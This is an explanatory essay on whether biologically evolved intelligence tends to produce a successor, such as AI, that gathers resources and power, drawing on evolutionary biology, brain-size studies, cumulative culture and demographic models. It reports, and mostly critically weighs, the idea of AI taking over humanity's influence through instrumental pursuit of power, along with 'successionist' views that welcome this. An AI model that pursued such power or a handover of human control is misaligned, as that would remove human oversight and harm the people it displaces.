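# Would intelligence that evolved biologically tend to produce a successor that pursues innovation, resources and power?

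## What exactly is being claimed?

In writing about the long-term future of intelligence, succession is the idea that an intelligent species tends to produce another intelligence, usually a machine, which takes over most of the species' influence and goes on to gather resources and power. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a newspaper letter, *Darwin among the Machines*, that described machines as humanity's successors. In 2025 Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped to found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable", and gave a four-step argument for it.

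The claim has three linked parts: clever animals eventually make something cleverer, the new thing ends up in charge, and it keeps inventing and acquiring resources and power.

1. An evolved intelligence brings about another intelligence.
2. The new intelligence comes to hold most of the influence that the old one held.
3. The new intelligence pursues innovation, resources and power.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A species could build minds far better than its own and keep them as tools. *Will malign AI agents control the future?* (AI Impacts, 2023) observes that people do not generally lose power by owning software far superior to them. It also doubts that being the most intelligent puts an agent in charge, since intelligence among animals does not generally go with dominance. A successor could also take charge and then pursue neither innovation nor expansion.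 And a species might innovate and expand without producing a successor.

The probability of the whole claim is

$$P(1,2,3)=P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2).$$

Someone who gives each of the three links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. To be 80% sure of the whole claim, they would need to give each link nearly 93%. A machine that seeks power is more likely to end up with it, so link 3 is probably more likely if link 2 holds than it is on its own. Multiplying three stand-alone guesses may well therefore give too low a result.

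### Successors, resources and power

A *successor intelligence* is one that an earlier intelligence brings about and that comes to hold most of the influence the earlier one held. "Intelligence" here means a kind of mind, not an individual, so a line of engineered humans who took over the firms, the armies and the courts would count, but a daughter who takes over her mother's firm does not. Calling AIs part of humanity would not change who holds the influence, even if, as Sutton told Patel, it is "our choice" whether to regard them that way.

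*Resources* are matter, energy, space, computing capacity and money, which can all serve many ends. *Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, even when others oppose them. A person can have resources but little power, such as a lottery winner who cannot change a law. *Innovation* means finding and adopting new methods or designs that work better than those in use, so unused patents and change for its own sake don't count. An agent can pursue all three without wanting any of them for its own sake, because they help achieve so many other goals (philosophers call this thesis instrumental convergence).

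A successor can replace the old intelligence, absorb it or merge with it. Medieval Egypt is a small human example of replacement. The Ayyubid sultans bought boys from the steppe and trained them as slave soldiers, called Mamluks. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan, and they then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

In absorption, the old party survives as part of the new one. For example, mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that once lived freely. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) traces the complex cell to likely bacterial and archaeal ancestors (archaea are a second group of single-celled organisms without a nucleus). Mitochondria still divide, but they cannot live outside the cell, and most of the genes they depend on are now in its nucleus.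 Neither ancestor had a mind, so the example illustrates what absorption is but not how likely it is among intelligences.

A merger between humans and AI would leave no clear line between the old intelligence and the new. The best-known version of this idea is still only a proposal. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* recounts that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence or work out how to merge with it. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then hands over to it. The most extreme form of merger would be uploading human brains to computers, which nobody has done.

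Sutton's phrase "augmented humans" includes merger between humans and machines, which makes his forecast much easier to satisfy. Either a machine takeover or a population of people with improved brains would fulfill it, so the forecast is also less informative about what the world would look like.

### What "tend" could mean

Sutton calls succession "inevitable", which fits the strongest reading of "tend", that evolved intelligence produces a successor in nearly every case. A single species that had the ability and ample time but produced no successor would be strong evidence against this claim. We have no sample of civilisations to count, so support would have to come from a mechanism that works on any evolved intelligence, whatever its politics or temperament.

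On a weaker reading, succession happens more often than not, so a single exception would not refute the claim. But assessing it requires estimating how often succession happens, and it is hard to decide what to count. The available evidence is a set of rough analogies (how often a new system of inheritance, an institution or a hired army has displaced the party it served) and a judgement of how common and how strong the incentives to build a successor would be.

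The remaining reading gets by with far less. Succession may be rare, and the lineage in which it happens may simply outgrow the rest. Take a thousand civilisations of equal size, one of which produces a successor that doubles its holdings every century while the others stand still. After ten centuries the successor holds 1,024 units against 999 for all the others together, slightly over half. After twenty it holds 99.9%. More generally, if a fraction $p$ of the starting total grows by a factor $g$ in each period and the rest stays constant, the growing part's share after $t$ periods is

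$$\frac{p\,g^t}{p\,g^t+(1-p)}.$$

So "most civilisations never produce a successor" and "successors hold nearly everything" can both be true. The relevant evidence for this reading is about whether expansion can continue for that many doublings and whether anyone can stop it. Observations of the sky also matter, because a lineage that had been outgrowing the rest for long enough should be visible. The same arithmetic applies within a single species, where a majority's refusal to build a successor may not decide the outcome if a minority builds one.

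### Selection, and what it needs

Outgrowing the rest resembles natural selection and is easily confused with it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary in some trait, that offspring resemble their parents in that trait, and that individuals with different versions of it leave different numbers of offspring. When all three conditions hold, the population changes without anyone having to plan it.

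The biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant watched this happen on Daphne Major, a small island in the Galápagos. The medium ground finches there differ in beak depth, and chicks take after their parents. In 1977 a drought left mostly large, hard seeds. Most of the finches died, but those with deep beaks survived more often, and the next generation had deeper beaks. The trend reversed after the very wet year of 1983 because small seeds became plentiful.

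Cultural evolution is change in socially learned knowledge, skills and institutions as people copy some of them more than others. For example, medieval European merchants kept their accounts in Roman numerals. Some then adopted Hindu–Arabic digits, which make written calculation much easier. Apprentices copied masters and competitors copied each other, and over several centuries the new digits almost completely replaced Roman numerals in ledgers, without any need for the merchants' genes to change.

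The economist Robin Hanson, in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, treats both processes as special cases of one rule: if things tend to cause similar future things that share this tendency, the tendency spreads wherever it can. By this rule, an AI system that inherits human culture is literally a descendant of humanity. The rule is so broad that Hanson accepts that a kicked pebble has "descendants" when it knocks another pebble along, though friction soon ends the line. Calling AI systems descendants therefore does not establish that they will pass on their traits faithfully enough for selection to work on them. Sutton told Patel that future AIs "may not be replicated at all", because other AIs may design them afresh. If he is right, AIs would meet the heredity condition only to the extent that each generation reuses designs and methods from the last, which might be very little.

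### One planet, seen from inside

Humanity is the only technological intelligence anyone has observed, so there is only one case for link 1, and it is still in progress. There are no cases yet for links 2 and 3, because nobody has a record of a completed succession from one kind of intelligence to another that it built.

A single case would be weak evidence even if it were drawn at random, and this one was not. Only histories that produce observers can be observed from within, and the resulting bias in the evidence is called an *observer selection effect*. For example, anyone who asks whether life is common must live on a planet where life arose. *Origins of Life* (2017) explains that finding life on our own planet is therefore equally probable whether life is common or rare, so it does not favor either hypothesis.

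Some people have hoped to get more out of the one case by looking at its timing: life appeared early on Earth, so presumably it appears easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, worked out how much this is worth. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which life arises on a suitable planet. Let $\Delta t_1$ be the time from the planet's becoming habitable to the first traces of life, and $\Delta t_2$ the time from its becoming habitable to the last moment at which life could begin and still lead to observers by now. Given that observers exist, the probability of a start as early as Earth's is

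$$\frac{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}.$$

This is close to 1 when $\lambda$ is very large and close to $\Delta t_1/\Delta t_2$ when $\lambda$ is very small. The early start can therefore favour "life arises easily" over "life almost never arises" by a factor of at most about $\Delta t_2/\Delta t_1$. Spiegel and Turner's optimistic timings ($\Delta t_1$ = 0.2 billion years, $\Delta t_2$ = 3 billion years) give a factor of 15. Their conservative timings (0.8 and 0.9 billion years) give a factor of only 1.1. By one common convention, a factor under 10 gives no strong reason to prefer either hypothesis.

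Their subject was the origin of life, but similar reasoning applies to succession. People whose species has not yet produced a successor will see the same incomplete record whether 99% of intelligent species eventually produce one or only 1% do.

A biased sample can still be useful if the direction of the bias is clear. *Bayesian evidence for the prevalence of waterworlds* (2016) illustrates this with human running speed. If the only data came from an Olympic 100 metres final, we couldn't infer the average speed, but we could be confident that a fair sample of the population would not be much faster. Earth may be a similarly biased sample, which would make it a poor guide to how far a typical planet gets but a somewhat better guide to the upper end.

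Traits that evolved repeatedly on Earth are more helpful evidence. Mills and colleagues report that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, but human existence required them in only one line of descent. The other 39 cases are therefore largely free of the selection effect and suggest that eyes evolve easily. Traits that evolved only once are harder to interpret, because they may be improbable, or other lineages may have had them and died out. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) inferred from when such traits appeared that some of them would usually take longer than the Earth's lifetime to evolve. Mills and colleagues propose instead that no step was inherently improbable and that life had to wait for the planet's surface to become hospitable. Both teams have only Earth's history to work from, which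 may be why the question remains unsettled.

### Forecast and approval

Whether succession will happen and whether it would be good are separate questions, but writers easily move from one to the other. After giving Patel his four steps, Sutton acknowledged that the outcome could be good or bad, then encouraged people "to think positively about it". In the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he described AI as possibly the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", then used the words "in which case" to introduce how people ought to receive it.

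T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had been Darwin's most combative public defender, attacked this kind of inference in his 1893 Oxford lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*. He granted that evolution produced humanity's moral sentiments, but said it produced the immoral ones too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere cooled, he pointed out, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae, and nobody would call that an improvement. A successor that won every contest with humanity would have shown that it was fit for those contests, not that it was better. The point applies equally to people who dread succession, since an outcome can't be ruled out because it would be awful.

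Huxley also made an empirical claim. He thought that people, by combining their intelligence and will, could hold the "cosmic process" in check for longer than recorded history, though not for ever. If he was right, what people approve of can affect what happens, so the forecast has to take it into account.

The present dispute is over "successionism", the view that AI ought to take over from humanity. Sigal Samuel of Vox, in *The people who want AI to replace humanity* (2026), described a symposium in New York whose organiser, Daniel Faggella, wants people to build a "worthy successor". According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Faggella means an intelligence so capable and wise that people would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. This definition requires people's approval, so it leaves open whether anything companies build would meet it. The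 computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold such views but that those few have great influence.

Others make the forecast but hate the outcome. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, argued in *The Silent Consensus* (2026) that many people in the field expect humans to lose their primacy through ordinary market competition, as one company after another finds that human managers slow it down. Some of them welcome this and others are resigned to it. Ball rejects the outcome outright, but concedes that it is hard to describe how humans would stay in control alongside far more intelligent machines. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), offers a reason to discount the consensus. AI risk is painful to think about, so ideas that present humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable should spread well, whether or not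 they are true. That seems right to me, but reassuring denials should spread well for the same reason.

The difference between the two questions is clearest in an exchange that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*. Axios reported that critics saw a wish to surrender human decisions to AI in the worldview of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei replied that handing governance to AI is "a terrible idea" and that democratic processes should govern AI. Mowshowitz believes him but is still worried. He writes that most leaders of AI companies do not want a handover but have no better plan for what happens once superintelligent systems exist.

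## Does the history of life favour intelligence and the capture of resources?

The idea that intelligence keeps growing and gathering resources would be more plausible if both trends began long before humans existed. The biological evidence for a long rise in energy capture is fairly good, but the evidence for a rise in intelligence is much weaker. The two need not go together, since a forest captures a great deal of energy without brains.

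### The case for a trend

Lotka (1922), in *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*, gave the energy argument its classic form. Bettencourt's *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution* starts the argument from the fact that every organism must harvest available energy (energy that can do work, such as sunlight or sugar). Organisms that harvest more can sustain larger populations and more mass. Natural selection therefore "tends to make this energy flux a maximum", as far as the constraints on the organisms allow. If one of two grasses in a meadow catches more light, it has more sugar to turn into seeds and will make up more of next year's meadow.

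Bettencourt thinks this must be true because it follows from the laws of physics, but physics guarantees only the first step. Extra energy helps an organism to leave descendants only if it goes into surviving and breeding, and harvesting it has drawbacks of its own. Lotka allowed for this when he wrote, as quoted on the website neoscenes, that the advantage goes to organisms that direct energy "into channels favorable to the preservation of the species". Sometimes an organism does better by needing less. Cave fish have lost their eyes, which take a lot of energy to maintain, and tapeworms have lost their guts. Van Valen, in *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, likewise held that selection maximises the energy available for expansion only locally, and not as a universal law.

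The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij proposes a more specific mechanism, escalation, in which organisms adapt largely to their enemies, so improvements on one side favour improvements on the other. Crabs with stronger claws favour snails with thicker shells, which in turn favour crabs with still stronger claws. Vermeij uses "power" in the physicist's sense of energy per unit time, which is narrower than the ability to bring about outcomes. One of his examples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Evolution of Power*, is the Pacific salmon, whose swimming muscle makes up 60% of its body mass. Vermeij expects competition to raise the power of whole ecosystems wherever non-identical living things compete for resources. If he is right, the trend would hold on other planets too.

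Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Life, Death and Energy*, deny that high metabolic power has any inherent advantage. Their "equal fitness paradigm" relies on a trade-off between pace and time. Across species, the rate at which a gram of body produces new biomass falls roughly as $M^{-1/4}$, where $M$ is body mass, while the time between generations rises roughly as $M^{1/4}$. The biomass that a gram of body produces per generation is therefore about the same for large and small animals:

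$$M^{-1/4}\times M^{1/4}=M^0=1.$$

An animal 10,000 times as heavy as a mouse produces biomass at a tenth of the mouse's rate per gram, but its generations last ten times as long, so each gram produces the same amount per generation. *Energetics and evolutionary fitness* (2025) objects that this equal fitness paradigm assumes a closed system with a constant supply of energy, whereas the fossil record indicates that living space and access to energy have grown. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the total energy flowing through life can grow over hundreds of millions of years while mice and deer remain equally fit at any one time.

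The biologist Olivia Judson described this growth in *The energy expansions of evolution* (2017). *Bioenergetics evolution* lists her five epochs as geochemical energy, sunlight, oxygen, flesh and fire. Early microbes lived off chemical reactions in water and rock, and some of their descendants began to capture sunlight. One kind of photosynthesis gave off oxygen as waste, and organisms that used oxygen to break down their food got far more energy from it. Animals then spread by eating other organisms, and much later the human lineage learned to control fire.

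Each new source added to the older ones, so life's access to energy increased. It is harder to say whether anything drove that increase. A lineage that finds a new source seldom gives it up, so the number of sources could rise even if every discovery was an accident. Most lineages also did not adopt the later sources. *Bioenergetics evolution* notes that the first three underpin almost all the diversity of living microbes.

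### Driven and passive trends

The palaeobiologist Daniel McShea worked out how to tell these possibilities apart in *Mechanisms of Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (1994). In a *driven* trend, a trait increases in lineages more often than it decreases. In a *passive* trend, increases and decreases are equally common, but lineages start near a lower limit, so there is room to spread only upward. Stephen Jay Gould applied the idea to the whole history of life in *Full House* (1996). He argued that life had to start out simple because there is a minimum complexity below which nothing can live.

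A random walk shows how much a passive trend can achieve. Suppose that a thousand lineages start at complexity 0, the minimum. At every step each lineage tosses a coin and moves up or down by one, except that a lineage at 0 stays there if the coin says "down". After $n$ steps the average complexity is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}.$$

After 100 steps, the average complexity is about 7.5 and the most complex lineage has typically passed 30. After 10,000 steps, the average is about 79 and the most complex lineage has typically passed 300. No lineage had a better than even chance of going up at any step, and the most likely value is still 0, but anyone who looked only at the most complex lineage would see steady progress.

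If the coin lands "up" 60% of the time instead, the average position after 10,000 steps is about 2,000, and almost no walks are still near the bottom.

McShea's tests follow from this contrast. One is to check whether the minimum has risen. Another is to take lineages well above the lower limit and see whether their descendants increase more often than they decrease. For life as a whole, the minimum has not risen, since bacteria are still everywhere, which is why Gould thought life's trend towards complexity was passive. Particular groups can still have driven trends. The palaeontologist John Alroy (1998) compared North American fossil mammals and found that new species were on average about 9% heavier than older species in the same genus.

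Even a real tendency towards greater complexity may have nothing to do with usefulness. *Evolutionary Success* (2023) describes McShea and Robert Brandon's "zero-force evolutionary law", under which the parts of an organism accumulate accidental changes and become more different from each other when selection is absent. This differentiation is a form of complexity, but it isn't intelligence.

A passive trend would still produce some very intelligent species eventually. That is enough for the weakest reading of "tend" if one successful lineage can outgrow the rest. But progress would keep slowing. In the coin-tossing model, doubling the record takes about four times as many steps, compared with about twice as many for a driven trend with a constant bias.

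### Do large brains pay?

An adult human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy. Selection should favour such an organ only where it helps survival and reproduction enough to outweigh the energy it uses. Birds that people have introduced to new parts of the world offer a test of this.

In *Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments* (2005), Daniel Sol and colleagues collected the outcomes of more than 600 introductions of birds to regions where they were not native. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. They also tended to be more inventive in finding food, and the analysis suggested that this inventiveness explained their success. The design has an advantage over comparing birds in their home ranges, because what happened after release can't have caused the size of the brain.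 Its weakness is that people didn't choose at random which birds to release.

Other bird studies mostly agree. *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* used data on adult mortality from more than 300 natural populations of 220 species. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) compared over 1,200 species and found larger relative brains where the environment varies more. That correlation doesn't show whether the birds had large brains before they moved into variable environments. A study reported by Birding Wire found that species that already had big brains were more likely to colonise such environments, which leaves open why their brains grew. Birds can also survive hard winters without large brains. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* gives the example of grouse,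 which live in variable habitats all year round with relatively small brains.

The pattern looks very different among living mammals. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) scored 474 species from 21 orders from 0 ("least concern") to 4 ("critically endangered") using the Red List, the standard catalogue of threatened species. They then compared models of how brain mass, body mass, breeding and population density could produce those scores, allowing for similarities between related species. In the best models, species with large brains for their body size had longer pregnancies and later weaning, which in turn were associated with a higher risk of extinction.

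In a further regression, longer pregnancy and later weaning both went with higher risk. On the scale of underlying risk, the coefficient was 0.49 for length of pregnancy (95% credible interval 0.08 to 1.05) and 0.51 for age at weaning (0.16 to 0.81). The coefficient for brain mass itself was 0.41, but the interval ran from −1.07 to 2.11, so any direct effect could either raise or lower risk. Among the 94 primate species, however, larger brains went with higher risk even after the team had accounted for slow breeding and low population density.

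These results mostly concern how mammals cope with people. Among the 228 species threatened by hunting or other direct exploitation, slower breeders were clearly at higher risk. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues found no significant relationship among the 40 species that faced habitat loss without exploitation, though 40 species may be too few to detect one.

Evidence from before humans became a threat suggests the opposite. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* reports the biologist Eric Abelson's finding that, over the past 40 million years, most carnivore species with brains twice the size had considerably lower odds of extinction at any given time. Brain size made little difference for the largest 10% of species. So the mammal study doesn't refute the bird studies. Large brains seem to have been a net benefit in many settings until humans, with larger brains and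 better weapons, changed the conditions. A species that breeds slowly may be unable to replace the animals that hunters shoot, even if it can outwit leopards.

### Clever animals that never took over

Complex cognition has evolved more than once, as expected if intelligence is often an advantage. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, octopuses solve puzzles to get at food, killer whales pass on hunting techniques and chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. The last common ancestor of crows and chimpanzees lived more than 300 million years ago. The ancestor they share with octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a very simple brain.

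Their nervous systems also evolved similar solutions. *Bird brains* describes a count in which songbirds (which include crows) and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of a similar size. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* (Barron, Halina and Klein, 2023) places vertebrates and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) in the same class of "computational architecture", in which several subsystems process information in parallel and feed their results back to each other. Bird forebrains are arranged in clusters and the mammalian cortex in layers, but Barron and colleagues think the two probably do the same job.

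Crows, octopuses and whales are better evidence than humans because, as with the eyes that evolved outside the human line, our existence did not depend on them. They suggest that complex cognition is fairly easy to evolve once there are large, active animals with nervous systems. But none of them gained control of its environment, even though some dolphins and their relatives have had large brains for something like 15 million years, and this counts against the rest of the claim.

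Each of them has some obvious handicap. Most octopuses live only a year or two and die at about the time their eggs hatch, so they can't teach their young. Whales have no hands and can't light a fire. But some handicap is presumably normal, and Vermeij (2019), in *Power, competition, and the nature of history*, warns that the repeated evolution of a useful trait need not imply any long-term direction. These lineages did not have equal time, and human expansion may have blocked the others, so the record can't be read as a success rate of one in four or five.

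### Success by weight

*Evolutionary Success* compares evolution to tennis, where a player can succeed by winning or by changing the game. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) provides figures for testing both kinds of success. It combines hundreds of studies to estimate how much carbon each group of organisms contains.

| Group | Biomass (billion tonnes of carbon) | Relative to humans |
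|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 |
| Bacteria | 70 | about 1,200 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Termites | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.1 |

Humans outweigh all wild mammals roughly ninefold. This comparison best supports the idea that the history of life favours intelligence, because other mammals have bodies and needs similar to ours. Part of the gap exists because humans depleted wild mammals. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that the mass of wild mammals has fallen by a factor of about six since before the great human-era extinctions, from 0.04 to 0.007 billion tonnes, while the mass of all mammals together has roughly quadrupled.

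Livestock account for most of that increase, and their total mass exceeds that of humans. Cattle and pigs have done very well by the standard of natural selection, which is the number of copies a lineage leaves, but people decide when they breed and die. A lineage can therefore multiply enormously without having power, so growth in numbers alone would not show that a successor, or humanity under one, controlled anything.

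If success means capturing matter, intelligence has been a minor strategy so far. Termites together weigh roughly as much as humans, and bacteria, which have no neurons, outweigh humans about a thousandfold, although that estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. Bacteria also live in places where people can't, including rock far below the sea floor.

Humanity's weight, however, understates its effect on the rest of life. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants, and so of life on Earth, has fallen by about half since civilisation began. Humans also rank differently by energy use than by weight. Eight billion human bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts, while human industry, transport and homes use nearly 20. By Lotka's measure, most of the energy humans capture never passes through a human body. The publisher's description of Vermeij's book, on Summerfield Books,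 calls the modern economy the first monopoly over the biosphere by a single species, and a continuation of trends as old as life. The claim of a first monopoly is roughly right if "monopoly" means the ability to alter any ecosystem. It is harder to accept that this continues earlier trends, because they never concentrated such control in one species.

### What gave humans their dominance

The obvious explanation is that humans are individually much cleverer than other apes. Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a version of this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007). They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and choosing a tool that would work. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution, following someone's gaze and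 working out what a person was trying to do.

On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% correct, and the orangutans got about 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% and both kinds of ape only about 35%. If general intelligence explained the children's advantage, they should have been ahead on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have a special early talent for learning from others, which gives them access to everything their group knows.

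The comparison was not entirely fair to the apes. Human experimenters ran the tests, so the chimpanzees, unlike the children, had to learn from another species. And adult humans are far better at physical reasoning than adult chimpanzees. The cultural explanation predicts this gap, since adults have had years of teaching, but one would also expect it if human brains take longer to mature.

Better evidence comes from cases in which people with ordinary human brains lack the right culture. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived comfortably. The explorers knew that nardoo, a local fern, was edible, but they did not prepare it as the Yandruwandha did, so it probably destroyed vitamin B1 in their bodies. Both men died. The safe method had developed over many generations, and two intelligent men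 with every reason to work it out did not do so in time.

Anthropologists call this process *cumulative culture*. People learn a technique, improve it slightly and pass on the improved version, until the result is beyond what anyone could invent alone. This explains why farms, cities and large populations appeared so late, which brain size can't. *Homo sapiens* has existed for around 300,000 years, and for more than 95% of that time there were no farms or cities and the world held at most a few million people. Brains did not grow when the population later rose to eight billion, but the stock of tools, crops and institutions did, and so did the number of people adding to it.

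Individual intelligence still matters, because teaching can't give an animal skills that its brain is unable to learn. Barron and colleagues review rival accounts of what set humans apart, including symbolic language, shared intentions and finer control over sequences of actions. They favour the explanation that human brains can reorganise their own flow of information. They also raise a problem for explanations based on language. Language is very useful once everyone has it, but natural selection can't favour a trait for its future benefits, so the first steps must have been useful for some other reason. Cumulative culture faces a similar problem, because a talent for copying is of little use when there is not much to copy. This may partly explain why so many intelligent lineages never developed cumulative culture.

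## Do human societies keep innovating and expanding?

If cumulative culture depends on how many people add to it, innovation should speed up as populations grow. The late appearance of farms and cities roughly fits this. According to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, farming began independently in about a dozen regions after the climate stabilised at the end of the last ice age. So many separate origins suggest that humans were likely to invent farming, at least once the climate allowed it.

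### More people, more ideas

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this process. It starts from the fact that an idea, unlike a plough, doesn't wear out or run short when more people use it. Inventing the wheel takes the same effort whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

Let $A$ be the level of technology and $p$ the population, and keep the amount of land fixed. Output is

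$$Y=A\,p^{a},\qquad 0<a<1.$$

Since $a$ is less than 1, doubling the number of farmers on the same land less than doubles the harvest. Income per person, $y=A\,p^{a-1}$, therefore falls as the population grows. Kremer follows Malthus in assuming that the population rises when income is above some level $\bar y$ and shrinks when income is below it. It settles where the two are equal:

$$p=\left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-a)}.$$

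With $a=2/3$, technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people, each no richer than before.

The other half of the model is about where technology comes from. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, so technology grows at the rate $g\,p$, where $g$ measures how inventive each person is. Putting the two halves together gives

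$$\text{growth rate of population}=\frac{g\,p}{1-a}.$$

This is much faster than exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25, and the population becomes infinite after 200 years. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two fellow engineers fitted a curve of this kind to world population and announced, presumably as a joke according to Kremer, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

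The curve fits well up to about 1960, though. World population grew about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and the year 1, 0.07% a year from then until 1600, and 2% a year in the 1960s. The early figures are rough estimates from archaeology, but early growth was clearly tiny.

Many things could explain why a single world population grew faster and faster, so Kremer also compared separate populations. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If the model is right, the larger regions, which started with more people, should have advanced faster.

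| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Old World led, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who had fewer kinds of tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If every order were equally likely, the two rankings would match by chance 1 time in 24 for the four regions that stayed inhabited, or 1 time in 120 with Flinders Island included.

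Those odds overstate the evidence. A larger landmass also has more wild plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The model also predicts the ranking better than the sizes of the gaps. When Kremer set it to match the Old World, it predicted about 0.06 people per square kilometre in the Americas, a sixth of the density he estimated. Still, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology advances at its own pace regardless of population size.

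### Richer, with fewer children

Kremer's formula stopped predicting population growth soon after the 1960s. His main regression implies that a population of 8 billion should grow by about 4% a year, but actual growth is now below 1%. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and now have little more than two. In South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth in two generations, the average is below one.

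The Malthusian half of the model fails because people who became richer stopped using their extra income to have more children. Kremer knew this and gave a fuller version in which population growth rises with income up to a point and then falls, perhaps because parents' time becomes more valuable and children's education takes longer. In this version, technology eventually improves faster than the population can grow, which raises incomes past the turning point. Innovation therefore slows population growth without any famine or disaster.

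What happens to innovation afterwards depends on whether ideas get harder to find. The economist Charles Jones proposed a more general equation, which Kremer adopts:

$$\text{growth rate of technology}=\frac{g\,p}{A^{1-\phi}}.$$

If $\phi=1$, the denominator is 1, so a constant population keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If $\phi$ is below 1, as Jones thought more plausible, a constant population still produces new ideas, but they add a smaller fraction to existing technology each year. Steady growth in technology then requires a growing number of inventors.

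The demographic transition, as researchers call this change, is probably the best counterexample in human history to the idea that evolved creatures always expand when they can. Natural selection shaped people's desires, but contraception and careers let them satisfy those desires without leaving many descendants. The transition is weaker evidence against the pursuit of resources, because people in rich countries have fewer children but use far more energy each. Low birth rates are also not certain to last. The Amish of North America have large families and keep most of their children in the community, so their population doubles roughly every 20 years. A small group like this could eventually outnumber everyone else if its descendants keep wanting large families.

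### War and the size of states

Kremer's model leaves out rivalry between societies, which many historians think made them large and inventive. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested this view against the main alternative explanations. They used data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BC and AD 1900 from Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological information. The regions included places on every inhabited continent where complex societies arose early, late and in between.

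The team measured complexity in three ways: the size of a society (its population, territory and largest town), the number of levels in its hierarchies, and how specialised its government was. They then took 17 possible causes, including irrigation, trade, class divisions, belief in punishing gods, farming and war, and tested how well more than 100,000 combinations of them predicted a society's complexity a century later. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation between armies and empires, which could exist because empires can afford armies.

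Farming and war were clearly the best predictors of all three measures. The strongest single predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry, followed by other military technology and by how productive and how old farming was. Models that replaced war with public works, trade and the management of information did so much worse that they had essentially no support by the usual statistical standard. Reverse causation is unlikely for cavalry, because stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea invented mounted warfare and empires had to copy them.

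This evidence calls for caution because the Seshat databank mostly measures the sophistication of weapons, which Turchin and colleagues treat as a sign of how intense war was, and iron makes ploughs and axes as well as swords. Iron and cavalry also spread from region to region across Eurasia, so the 35 regions are not independent cases. Other researchers have not settled the matter with separate data. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found that six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity in its sample drew on Seshat, and Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, describes anthropologists as still divided over how war relates to farming and centralised states.

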